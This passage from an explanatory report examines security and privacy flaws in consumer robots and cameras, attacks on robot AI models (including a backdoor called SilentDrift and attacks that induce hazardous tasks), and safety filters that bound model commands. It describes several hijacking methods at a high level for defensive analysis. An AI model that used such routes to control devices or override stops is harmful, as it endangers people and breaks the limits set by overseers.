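| Hookii lawnmower | 9 | Root access without a login, and a shared password that led to a server with 267 connected robots |
| Hypershell exoskeleton, which helps its wearer walk | 12 | No login over Bluetooth, with 177 commands available, some of which control the motors |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | Motor commands without a login, and firmware updates without a signature check |

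The lawnmower shows how a small omission can affect a whole fleet. The agent found the shared password on one robot, used it to connect to the maker's server, and discovered that the server still had its default administrator password. The team confirmed that it could send commands to any of the connected mowers.

The physical risks are less well established. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say an attacker up to about 70 metres away could switch off the window cleaner's suction while the device is on the glass, but that distance comes from the radio module's data sheet. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), written by one of the researchers, gives the same distance for the exoskeleton.

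At most 32 of the 38 problems are confirmed security flaws, which is still a lot for three products. Of the other six, the team found two by reading code and did not confirm them with a working attack, saw a third only once, and inferred a fourth from a chip's usual settings. The last two concern data protection rather than a way to break in.

The agent took about seven hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts, but the team did not measure these times under controlled conditions. In a separate exercise, a human team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours and got similar results. The paper's summary says that finding these flaws would once have taken months, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of less than one working week.

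The researchers have a commercial interest in the result. Several work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI and a defensive system for robots, and the paper recommends AI-based defences. IOActive sells security assessments. These interests cast little doubt on the missing logins, but they are a reason for caution about the broader claim. Experts guided the agent throughout, and nobody tested whether a beginner could do the same.

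Many of the flaws were also easy to find. According to IOActive's article, they are of the same types its researchers found in robots in 2017. AI models can now find subtler errors in other software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs without hints. Makers can use such models to check a robot before releasing it, but this helps only if they are willing to act on the results. Hypershell told the team that it was not accepting reports of flaws from outside researchers.

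### What the flaw counts leave out

In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could exploit the flaws in 897 of the 1,134 records it assessed (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. Only eight require the attacker to touch the hardware. Most of the rest probably require an attacker who can already run software on the machine.

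Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) described flaws that someone could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other 128 may also have been fixed. For example, the reported firmware fix for UniBLEed might not count as confirmed because the flaw's discoverer has not checked it.

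The security company VicOne helped build the database. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral", but CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, says the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory organise the community's hacking village. This connection matters most for judgements, such as the group's estimate that 81 robot flaws could have serious physical effects, and less for facts such as whether a flaw requires a login.

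A more basic problem is that disclosed flaws are not a random sample of all flaws. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Suppose a cheap robot has 20 flaws and researchers find half of them, while an expensive one has 100 and they find 2%. The public record would show ten flaws in the cheap robot and two in the expensive one, although the expensive one is far less secure. Researchers also have good reason to look for flaws that allow remote attacks, which are more serious and attract more attention, so the 79.1% may overstate how common those flaws are.

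Many known flaws never enter the official records. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a developer suggested that the main US database had few robot flaws because people had not submitted them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose not to request CVE numbers for their 38 findings because they consider the CVE system ineffective. The records can also make one attack look like several, since UniPwn has separate CVE numbers for its different weaknesses.

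These figures also do not count attacks. Attackers may never exploit a serious flaw, and a criminal who finds one has good reason to keep it secret. If AI makes flaws easier to find, the number of disclosed robot flaws could rise sharply without robots becoming less secure or attacks becoming more common.

### Keys, start-up checks, messages, networks and updates

If each device has its own random key, an attacker who takes apart one lawnmower gets a key that opens only that lawnmower, not the whole fleet. The cloud must also check what each key or account is allowed to do. The second UniBLEed flaw bypassed the protection of individual keys because the cloud released them to the wrong people. Shark's robot vacuums had individual certificates, but one vacuum's certificate could be used to command other vacuums.

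Secure start-up prevents a device from running altered software when it is switched on. The processor contains a small program that nobody can rewrite and a way to recognise the maker's signature. This program checks the next one before running it, that one checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. The firmware must be signed for this to work, and Unitree's updates were not signed when AHA! examined them. The checks should also cover the AI model, or an intruder could replace it and leave everything else intact. Secure start-up does not stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in genuine software once the device is running.

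Messages inside the robot need protection too. ROS 2, a widely used middleware for robots, does not authenticate messages by default, so a program that joins the network may be able to read sensor data or send commands. With authentication, the sender uses a secret key k to calculate a short code for each message:

code = MACₖ(counter, command)

MAC stands for message authentication code. The robot repeats the calculation and accepts the command only if the codes match and the counter is higher than the last one it accepted. An attacker without the key k cannot calculate a valid code for a new command, and the counter prevents them from replaying a recorded one. The window cleaner had no such counter and accepted the same commands repeatedly.

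ROS 2 has security tools for this, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research that found weaknesses in the tools' design and a way to steal the keys. An attacker with root access can usually use the robot's own keys to send commands with valid codes. Authentication therefore works best against outsiders. The computer that controls movement should reject commands beyond fixed limits, whoever sends them.

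Owners can also keep robots and cameras on a separate network from office computers, so that an attacker who hijacks a device on one network cannot reach the other. For Unitree's robots, Mayoral-Vilches recommends using an isolated Wi-Fi network and switching off Bluetooth, though he adds that owners may have to hack the robot to secure it properly. A separate network does not isolate a device that has another connection. The Hookii lawnmower, for example, has its own mobile-data modem, which its owner has no documented way to disable.

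Devices need updates for as long as people use them, because researchers may find a flaw years after the sale. Unitree could add the missing ownership check in its cloud without any action by owners, but a firmware flaw remains until each robot receives the update. Some flaws may never be fixed. Laflamme disclosed two Go2 flaws in February 2026, and he reports that Unitree will probably leave one of them open in the EDU version because of that version's purpose. Its users may need direct access to the robot's internal messages for their own programs, and the same access lets an attacker on the network run code as root.

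## What the devices record and who can obtain it

Data exposure happens when somebody obtains information about people from a device without their agreement. An outsider can steal recordings from the device or its cloud service, and an intruder who takes over a robot can usually do this. Employees can open recordings they have no reason to see, and a company can design a device to send the company data without telling the owner. Someone who can see when a vacuum cleaner sends data, but not what it sends, may still be able to infer when the house is empty.

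In *SoK*, a 2026 review of robots that run on large AI models, Gong, Chen and colleagues count excessive data collection and retention as privacy problems in themselves, even if nobody steals the data.

### Maps, passwords and months of video

| Device | What it may hold | What somebody could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse camera | Video, sometimes sound, and a label and time for each person detected | Who works which shift, and when guards pass |
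| Face-recognition door | Face templates, enrolment photographs, entry times | Who was in the building, and when |
| Robot vacuum | Floor map, Wi-Fi password, and on some models pictures and sound | The layout of a home and which rooms people use |
| Robot lawnmower | Location, camera images, 3D map of the property | Where the property's boundaries are |
| Humanoid robot | Video, sound, 3D maps, joint positions | Conversations, and the layout of a workplace |

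The Hookii lawnmower that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined held more than 8.4 GB of logs and 456 MB of 3D mapping data, and it sent its location unencrypted every 30 seconds. Makers also hold sensitive data. Login details in the Hypershell exoskeleton's application data gave access to an estimated 3,300 or more support emails, including recovery codes for PayPal and Shopify accounts.

AI makes old recordings much easier to search. Suppose a warehouse keeps 90 days of video from 100 cameras, a total of 216,000 hours. A guard watching at eight times normal speed for eight hours a day would need 3,375 days to get through it. Software can instead turn each sighting of a face into a list of numbers. With 500 sightings per camera per day and 512 numbers per list, the 4.5 million lists would take up about 9 GB, and an ordinary computer could compare one face with all of them in seconds.

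At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the search would mistakenly return about 450 sightings of other people, few enough for a stalker to sort through by hand.

### One vacuum's certificate and 674,000 replies

Each Shark robot vacuum has a certificate, a file that it uses to prove its identity to the cloud. In July 2026 a researcher who publishes as tokay0 described extracting the certificate from a vacuum he had bought and using it to command a second vacuum, of a different model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, he could watch live video from the second vacuum's camera. The flaw also exposed home maps and Wi-Fi passwords, which the vacuums stored in readable form.

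As with the second UniBLEed flaw, the missing check was in the cloud. An attacker needed physical access to one Shark vacuum to get a certificate. Because of the missing check, they could then use it from anywhere to reach other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon cloud region, a group of data centres in one part of the world. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes a security tester who calls this a common design mistake.

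tokay0 watched one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of these, 673,816 devices (44%) replied in a way that indicated support for the command feature. That is not a count of hacked vacuums, because he took control only of vacuums he owned, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. It is not a count of exposed cameras either, since only some models have one.

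The replies also don't show how many certificates had excessive permissions. CyberInsider reports that another model with older firmware had certificates with stricter permissions. However, an attacker needs only one certificate with excessive permissions, and a vacuum with a stricter certificate might still accept commands sent with a different one. The number of vulnerable vacuums could be higher than 673,816, because the count covers only devices in one region that were online that day.

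tokay0 says he reported the flaw to SharkNinja, the maker, on 1 March. The company fixed it on 20 July, 141 days later and a week after he published. The fix was in the cloud, so owners did not have to install anything.

DJI's Romo vacuum had a similar flaw in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that a software engineer, who wanted to steer his own Romo with a game controller, found that its access token also worked for nearly 7,000 other Romos in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras, switched on their microphones and compiled floor plans. DJI fixed the flaw within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware.

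In 2024 Australia's ABC reported that strangers had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuums in people's homes in several US cities and shouted abuse through the speakers. The same year, two researchers showed at DEF CON that an attacker could take over Ecovacs robots by Bluetooth and switch on their cameras and microphones.

Fixed home cameras can be exposed more directly, without a fault in the maker's cloud. *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025) describes home camera flaws that affected about 25,000 units reachable from the open internet. As with Shark, this figure counts the devices an attacker might have reached, not those that were broken into.

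### Cameras in clinics, bedrooms and at border crossings

In March 2021 hackers gained administrator access to Verkada's system through a customer support server. They could watch live video from more than 150,000 cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Verkada had failed to take basic precautions, such as requiring strong passwords and properly encrypting customer data, while it advertised good security.

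Verkada settled in August 2024, agreeing to set up a security programme with regular outside assessments and to pay $2.95 million. The payment was a penalty for marketing emails that allegedly broke US rules on letting people unsubscribe. The FTC obtained no fine for the exposed video, so we can infer little from the case about the penalties a maker would face for such a failure.

A device maker's staff may be able to watch customers' recordings without breaking in. In a 2023 case against Ring, which makes doorbells and home cameras, the FTC said an employee had viewed thousands of recordings from at least 81 women's cameras, some of them in bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring had given employees and contractors access to customers' video whether or not their work required it. It agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds. Stronger passwords would not have protected those customers, because the employee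 was using access that Ring had granted.

Governments also try to obtain camera footage. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and allied agencies reported in the advisory *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* that a Russian military intelligence unit had tried to log in to cameras at border crossings, railway stations and military sites to track aid entering Ukraine. In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, about 81% were in Ukraine and 10% in Romania. The sample does not show how many attempts succeeded.

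A camera at a border crossing may record nothing its owner considers secret. Such footage was valuable to the Russian unit because the unit could combine it with footage from other cameras to follow a train from one station to the next. The owner may therefore badly misjudge who would want the footage.

### What the Unitree G1 sent to its maker

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, examined the data that a Unitree G1 sends out during ordinary operation. The robot encrypts its messages, so he captured them inside it, just before encryption. A ten-minute recording on 9 September 2025 contained reports of about 4.5 kilobytes each. They listed battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's tilt and heading, the state of its joints, the programs it was running, and its memory and processor use.

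The robot was set to send a report every 300 seconds. It connected to two servers within five seconds of starting, both in China according to Mayoral-Vilches. He found no request for consent, no way to opt out and no signal to people nearby that the robot was recording or sending data.

According to the paper's summary, the robot also transmitted audio and visual data, but the evidence for that is much weaker. One program listened continuously through the microphones, and the robot had software for streaming video to a cloud service, so it could have sent sound and pictures. In a shorter paper on the same robot, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm from their limited inspection that it did.

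The amount of data helps to narrow down what the robot sent. It transmitted 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes, which gives an average rate of:

187,378 × 8 / 600 ≈ 2,500 bits per second

That is far too little for ordinary video. Both papers also give a rate of 1.03 megabits per second, about 400 times higher, which would total 77 megabytes over the ten minutes. The higher rate is probably the speed of a short burst.

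Speech is harder to rule out. Ordinary voice compression needs at least about 6,000 bits per second, but a written transcript needs only 100 or 200. The 187,378 bytes would also hold about 40 of the reports, but one report every 300 seconds would produce only two or three. Most of the traffic is therefore unexplained, although some of it may be routine messages that keep the connection open. These totals exclude traffic to a third server, which the robot's chat program used.

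Unitree disputes the allegation of covert surveillance. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company says its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only with the user's permission. It says connected robots send basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region. Most of the captured data could reasonably count as health status. The robot's settings listed one server for China and another for everywhere else. This fits Unitree's account but does not show where either server is located.

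IEEE Spectrum wrote only that the data "could potentially include" audio and video, but some later accounts left out that uncertainty. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), for example, describes it as a reported finding that audio was repeatedly captured and sent to distant servers. According to humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, no independent audit of the full platform has resolved the disagreement.

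The privacy risk to people near the robot is better established. The shorter paper reports that the G1 sends sound, video and lidar data between its own programs without encryption, so someone on the same local network could intercept it.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the contents of a message but usually not its size, its timing or the server it goes to. Ulsmåg and colleagues investigated how much this reveals about a popular robot vacuum. They recorded its internet traffic during selected cleaning events and looked for association rules, which have the form "if the traffic shows pattern A, event B is happening". The confidence of such a rule is:

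confidence(A → B) = (periods with both A and B) / (periods with A)

Suppose a burst of large messages appears in 20 one-minute periods, and the vacuum starts cleaning in 18 of them. The rule "burst means cleaning" then has a confidence of 90%. Ulsmåg and colleagues used rules like this to identify certain events without decrypting the messages.

Working out what the people are doing takes another step. Suppose a vacuum runs during 25% of the hours when its owners are out and 5% of the hours when they are in, and they are out half the time. If an eavesdropper detects cleaning, the chance that the house is empty rises from 50% to:

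0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) ≈ 83%

If the vacuum follows a fixed schedule whether or not anybody is home, its traffic doesn't reveal whether the residents are away. A cleaning started through the app is more informative, and so is a two-week gap in a household that normally cleans every day. Ulsmåg and colleagues tested one vacuum and chose the events themselves, so their study shows that such inference is possible but not how reliably a burglar could do it.

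The household's internet provider and anyone who controls the router can see this information. A neighbour with a radio receiver can usually see the size and timing of Wi-Fi messages, but not which server they go to.

A maker could disguise the pattern by having the vacuum send messages of equal size at fixed intervals all day. One kilobyte per second is about 86 MB a day, which most home connections could handle. Live video would still stand out unless the vacuum constantly sent dummy data at video speeds.

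### Whether keeping data on the device solves the problem

Makers often respond to privacy concerns by processing data on the device. SharkNinja's *Connected Devices Privacy Notice* (2025) said images from a vacuum's camera "stay on your machine" and that the company did not access them. That may have accurately described what the company did, but tokay0 still watched live video from the second vacuum because the cloud could send commands to it.

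On-device processing removes some risks. If the cloud holds no video, nobody can steal months of it from there, and the maker's staff cannot browse it. An intruder at a company like Verkada would have to access each camera separately, which is slower and easier to notice. But if one cloud account can command every camera, the intruder can automate the work. A buyer should therefore ask what commands the cloud can send to the device, as well as what data the device sends to the cloud.

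Someone can still steal the device, or an attacker may be able to take it over by radio, as UniPwn showed with Unitree's robots. Its outputs can be sensitive even if the raw video never leaves the device. An alert that a certain employee entered at 02:10 reveals most of what the picture would have shown. Some robots also cannot do all their processing locally, because their planner runs in a data centre and needs the camera's footage.

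*A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) takes the opposite approach for a robot that guides people through therapy exercises. It moves recordings off the robot into encrypted cloud storage with restricted access, so the robot holds as little as possible. This makes sense where visitors could steal or tamper with the robot, but it makes the cloud a more valuable target. DART also gives each robot its own credentials, which work only for the messages that robot needs. That restriction would have blocked the Shark attack, and a maker can adopt it wherever the data is stored.

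### Shorter storage, user-held keys and access logs

Deleting recordings sooner limits what a thief finds on arrival. If a system keeps R days of video and an intruder copies everything for D days before anybody notices, the thief gets:

days of video exposed = R + D

If an intruder goes undetected for 60 days (D = 60), cutting storage from 365 days to 30 reduces the loss from 425 days of footage to 90. Cutting storage further to 7 days saves only another 23, so once storage is down to 30 days, the owner gains more by detecting intruders sooner. Deletion also has to cover the search index, because a thief who gets the face lists with times and places can still reconstruct where somebody went after the video is deleted.

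Storing data only briefly conflicts with the purpose of some robots. *Beyond Tasks* (2026) proposes robotic companions that adapt to a household by accumulating experience over long periods, and it leaves open how long they should keep the information. A robot could delete its recordings and keep only a conclusion drawn from them, such as which room to avoid at night, but that conclusion might still reveal that a baby sleeps there.

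With user-held keys, the camera encrypts its video so that only the owner's devices can decrypt it. Neither the maker's staff nor someone who copies the files from the cloud can watch the video. However, the cloud service cannot search the video for a face, and an owner who loses every copy of the key loses the recordings. Encryption also does not stop an intruder who controls the camera itself, because the intruder can get the picture before it is encrypted.

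Encryption also depends on checking who is at the other end. GCVE's *CVE-2024-52329* (2025) records that parts of Ecovacs's phone app did not properly validate the certificates that prove a server's identity. An attacker between the phone and the internet could pose as the real server and decrypt data the app sent.

Access logs record who opened which video and when. They are most useful for detecting misuse by staff, who have legitimate access and whom encryption may not keep out. A log might have exposed the Ring employee early if somebody had reviewed it, because the employee viewed thousands of recordings from women's cameras, which few support jobs require. The Verkada hackers lost their access only after Bloomberg contacted the company about the intrusion. Logs should also be kept where the system's administrators cannot edit them, because an intruder with an administrator's account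 could otherwise delete the evidence.

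## From a successful attack to an injury, and the limits that can prevent it

After an attacker fools or hijacks a robot, several more things have to go wrong before the robot injures anyone. Stealing a robot's recordings, by contrast, does harm as soon as they are copied.

### Five premises

The argument that vulnerable models make robots dangerous needs five premises:

1. An attacker can reach the robot's input.
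2. The attack changes the model's output.
3. The changed output is a hazardous motion.
4. Nothing independent of the model stops that motion.
5. A person is in the way.

The objection to premise 1 is that researchers usually give themselves access that a real attacker would have to obtain. A factory robot may work behind a fence with no internet connection, and an intruder close enough to tape up a printed pattern could do more damage with a hammer. The objection is good for fenced robots but poor for devices that work in shared spaces or report to a cloud. In May 2026 Andreas Makris, one of the researchers behind UniPwn, steered Yarbo robot lawnmowers in the US from his desk in Germany. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) reports that Makris was tracking more than 11,000 of them worldwide.

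Premise 2 often fails outside the laboratory, as it did in most of the traffic-sign trials on production cars. But an intruder who takes over a device doesn't need the premise to hold.

One objection to premise 3 is that most wrong outputs are merely useless. A gripper that misses a can of soup fails at its task without endangering anybody. But in Suh and colleagues' simulations, a frozen wrist camera often led the robot to press hard on things, even though nobody had chosen a harmful movement.

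The objection to premise 4 is probably the best of the five. Many machines that work near people have a protective stop or a force limit that operates independently of the model. Where these work, the first three premises can all be true without anyone getting hurt. The Yarbo mower also has a large red stop button, but Makris told Hollister that an attacker could release it with a remote command.

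Premise 5 is false most of the time, because people are seldom within a robot's reach and can usually step aside. But an intruder who can see through the robot's cameras can wait until someone is within reach. Makris, for example, could see Hollister before he drove the mower at him.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

Attack success rates come from trials in which the attacker already has access, so premise 1 is assumed. In CHAI, success meant the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, which is premise 2. In RoboHarm, the headline figure counted attempts at a hazardous task, which is closer to premise 3. Neither rate accounts for an independent stop or whether a person is present.

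Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of gaining access, the attack changes the output 90% of the time, and 10% of changed outputs are hazardous motions. The protective stop misses 5% of those, and a person is within reach 10% of the time. If each figure already assumes that the earlier steps happened, the chance of an injury per attempt is:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000225

That is about 1 in 4,400. Raising the attack's success rate to 100% would increase this chance by only a ninth. An attacker who could also disable the stop and wait for somebody to come close would raise it 200-fold, to 4.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a 90% success rate reported in a paper may be a very poor guide to the chance of injury. Even a small chance matters to the maker of a large fleet, because one attempt on each of 11,000 robots at 1 in 4,400 would injure about two people.

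The usual severity scores for software flaws have a similar gap. IOActive (2026) describes RVSS, a separate scoring system for robots that the company helped develop because the standard one misses effects on safety and the robot's surroundings.

### The record of injuries

The Yarbo test is the best-documented case of a hijacked robot touching a person. Hollister lay down behind the 200-pound mower with its blades off, and Makris drove it backwards onto his chest, then moved it off. Hollister was unharmed, but later wrote that the test was less safe than he had expected. The headline of Landymore's retelling, *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man*, omits that Hollister had volunteered.

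Incident registers can misrepresent such a test. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), an AI-written entry, lists physical danger to a person among the harms that had already occurred. It also puts the researcher in the mower's path, but the person there was the reporter, and the researcher was thousands of miles away. Counting such entries as injuries would give the wrong total.

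Other alarming reports also describe demonstrations. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a hacked robot that stabbed a "human" hand in a test. The robot dog in Antipov's headline went for a person during a demonstration for a security conference. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that the Robotic Hacking Community's count of physically dangerous flaws is not a list of proven attacks.

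Robots injure people even without an attacker. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* relies on a US government accident record from February 2019. A worker who was troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed its interlocked door, and the robot arm then ruptured their intestines. An interlock normally lets a machine run only when the door is shut, on the assumption that everybody is outside. If this one worked that way, closing the door from the inside would have allowed the machine to run with the worker in it.

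Outside observers cannot always tell whether an attack caused a robot to harm someone. Herda (2026), in *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*, reports that a robot kicked a small child in the stomach at an event. A fault, an operator's mistake or an intruder could cause such a kick, and investigators could tell which only from the robot's logs.

None of these cases is a confirmed injury from an attack, and such a case is hard to find anywhere. These cases show only that an attacker can make some commercially available robots press against a person, and that robots can injure people badly. The rate of injury from attacks is unknown, because nobody knows how many attacks criminals have tried. The scarcity of confirmed cases doesn't mean the rate is zero, since an investigator who sees a malfunctioning robot may never look for an intruder, and an intruder with root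 access can erase the logs.

### Three accounts of the main weakness

Researchers disagree about what most needs fixing, and some think it is the AI model. In an article that Oxford Martin School republished, the AI safety researcher Fazl Barez argues that engineers could once limit a robot's risk with a cage because they knew its path in advance, but that they can't know the path of a robot that plans as it goes. He writes that no factory test can predict what such a robot's model will do with an unfamiliar object in a messy kitchen.

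A second group blames ordinary software. In Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, Juraj Janosik, head of AI at the security company ESET, says attackers rarely enter through the machine itself. Instead, they steal a password or break into the fleet's management console, cloud service or update channel, and can then influence many robots at once. ESET has a commercial interest in this view because it sells protection for such systems, but the Yarbo, Shark and Hookii cases all fit his description.

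The third account blames the way designers combine parts that may each work correctly. Ma and colleagues make four claims for it:

1. **A sensible decision can be physically unsafe.** An order to grasp a fragile glass quickly is perfectly clear, but obeying it may require more acceleration than the gripper's friction can hold.
2. **The same action can have very different results.** Pushing an object to the edge of a table is harmless until somebody sits there.
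3. **Small errors grow as they pass round the loop.** A slightly wrong position leads to a wrong plan, which leads to a wrong movement.
4. **Safe steps do not add up to a safe whole.** For example, a robot could place each box steadily and still build a stack that topples.

Several experiments in earlier sections bear on the third claim. Let e be the robot's position error, c the new error that each step adds, and a the share of the old error that survives the robot's corrections:

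next e = a·e + c

If c is 1 mm and the robot corrects half of its error at each step (a = 0.5), the error never exceeds 2 mm. If it corrects nothing (a = 1), the error reaches 5 cm after 50 steps. If the existing error grows by 10% at each step (a = 1.1), the total reaches about 1.2 metres after the same 50 steps.

The SilentDrift backdoor exploited the middle case, and a frozen camera likewise leaves the robot unable to correct itself. The robot in *Beyond the Patch*, by contrast, usually recovered once the mustard bottle left its view. The third claim therefore holds for only some loops. A loop tends to shrink errors when its measurements are current and accurate, and attackers succeed by depriving it of such measurements.

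A more general weakness is that the survey reviews other people's studies and does not count incidents, so it cannot show that mismatched parts cause more failures than bad models or missing passwords. Almost any accident in a machine with several layers looks like a mismatch in hindsight. Feng and colleagues also argue that failures rarely stay in the layer where they begin, but knowing how damage spreads does not settle where a maker should spend money first.

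A better test is to ask which repair would have prevented a given harm. Individual passwords and proper access checks would probably have kept Makris out of the mowers, whereas a more capable model would not have. When a user orders a robot to mix bleach and ammonia, as in RoboHarm, the software is working as intended and the model is the obvious thing to fix. The fault in the mower's stop button lies in how the parts were combined, because the button is a good safety device on its own but the designers let remote software release it.

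For now, ordinary software flaws are probably the most direct way for an attack to cause an injury, because they give the attacker control of the motors and work on thousands of machines. The third account best explains why premise 4 is so often true. Barez and Janosik disagree about the cause but recommend much the same remedy, which is to put emergency stops and limits on movement where the AI cannot override them.

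### How much room a stop needs

The simplest limit outside the model is a protective stop, which halts the robot when somebody comes too close. Its designer has to work out how close that is. While the robot reacts and brakes, the person keeps walking and the robot keeps moving, so the separation distance S has three parts:

S = v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r·t_r + ½·v_r·t_b

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the time the robot takes to react and t_b the time it then takes to brake. The half appears because a robot that slows at a constant rate averages half its original speed while braking.

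Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in a further 0.3:

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 m

This distance doesn't include any margin for measurement errors or an outstretched arm. Most of it comes from the person's walking, so slowing the robot helps less than one might expect.

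Suppose a false reading makes the aisle appear empty to the scanner for half a second. The robot and the person approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so the delay adds 1.3 metres to S, bringing it to 2.19 metres. If the designer had allowed only 0.89 metres, the robot would hit the person at full speed after 0.34 seconds, about a quarter of a second before it began to brake, even though the stop worked as designed.

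The designer could allow 2.19 metres from the start, but the clear circle around a robot would cover six times as much floor, and the robot would stop far more often for people who were just passing. A less disruptive measure is to make the robot stop whenever its latest reading is too old. This detects a scanner that has stopped sending data, but not one that keeps sending fresh readings that falsely show an empty aisle.

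### A filter between the model and the motors

A stop is a crude limit, because the robot either works or does not. A safety filter instead checks each command on its way to the motors and changes an unsafe one as little as possible. One common design uses a control barrier function, h(x), which measures how much safety margin remains when the robot and its surroundings are in state x. It is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of danger. If the model's command is u_m, the filter sends the command u that solves:

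minimise ‖u − u_m‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

The first part means staying as close as possible to the model's output. The second is the barrier condition, in which dh/dt is how fast the margin changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but never faster than α times its current value. At the edge of danger the margin is zero, so it may not shrink at all.

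For example, if a robot must stay half a metre from people and is one metre from somebody standing still, the margin h is 0.5 metres. With α set to 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s. If the model outputs a speed of 0.3 m/s, the filter changes nothing. If it outputs 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s. When the margin has shrunk to 0.1 metres, the limit is 0.2 m/s.

If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the same condition at a margin of 0.5 metres requires the robot to back away at 0.6 m/s. A robot with a wall behind it cannot do that, so it has no permitted command. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the designer proves that the robot will always have a permitted command its motors can carry out. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *X-Safe* that many learned and hand-designed barrier functions for robot arms lack such a proof.

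### X-Safe and a filter that takes instructions in words

X-Safe, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses random sampling instead of barrier functions. At each step, it takes a region of joint positions around the current one, tries 1,024 random positions from it in a simulated copy of the scene, and cuts away the parts where the arm would hit something. It repeats this until a statistical test gives 99.5% confidence that at most 2% of the remaining region involves a collision. It then shortens the model's movement so that the arm stays inside that region. If the region has not passed the test after 12 rounds, a fallback moves the arm towards the middle of the region.

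*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a more flexible filter. A user writes a rule such as "avoid the milk box", and a trained network scores how likely the next movement is to follow it. If the score is too low, the filter looks for a safer movement. The team tested this only in simulation, with a controller that did not take the rule into account, so only the filter enforced it.

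| Test | Filter | Task completed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can, simulated arm | None | 73.3% | 31.3% of time steps |
| | RAIL, an earlier filter | 53.2% | 0.8% of time steps |
| | X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% of time steps |
| Picking and placing near an obstacle, real arm | None | 52% | All 25 runs |
| | X-Safe | 44% | None of 25 runs |
| Grabbing a block, simulated | None | 100% | 76% of runs |
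| | Written rule, camera input | 40% | 46% of runs |
| Wiping a table, simulated | None | 62% of the dirt | 84% of runs |
| | Written rule, camera input | 6% of the dirt | 72% of runs |

The two studies' collision figures are not comparable. A robot that hits something in one step of a 1,000-step run has collided in 0.1% of time steps but 100% of runs.

X-Safe's results are good for stationary obstacles. The paper's text gives 0.02% and its table gives 0.04%, but both are far below the 2% that Beaudin and colleagues expected from their guarantee. On the real arm, the drop from 52% to 44% is a difference of two runs out of 25, which could easily be chance. There were no collisions in those 25 runs, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 11% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A human operator deliberately tried to drive the arm into obstacles and failed, which matters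 for security because the filter's protection did not depend on who was giving the commands.

The remaining failures on the real arm came mostly from a livelock, in which the model kept pushing the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback kept pushing it away, so the arm made no progress. A fallback that simply stopped the arm did worse in simulation, cutting task success from 66% to 44%. X-Safe also interferes more than an ideal filter would. Near an obstacle, it shortens even movements that were already safe, so it altered movements in 54% of simulated time steps, compared with 22.5% for RAIL. Beaudin and colleagues leave moving people and spilled liquids to future work, so the tests don't cover the person in the aisle.

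The written-rule filter prevented some collisions but made the robot much less effective. In the wiping task, the robot wiped about a tenth as much dirt as before and still hit a forbidden object in 72% of runs. Poor vision only partly explains these results. When Tabbara and colleagues gave the filter exact positions from the simulator, collisions fell to 48% of runs in the wiping task but stayed at 46% in the grabbing task.

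The filter did respond to the words. In a separate test of grabbing, it let the robot touch an object that the rule did not mention in 74% of runs and the forbidden object in 26%. When the objects had not appeared in training, the robot touched the forbidden one in 52% of runs. Tabbara and colleagues offer no guarantee, and a user who typed "avoid the child" would be relying on a filter trained on milk boxes and wine bottles.

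### A stop that the attacker can reach

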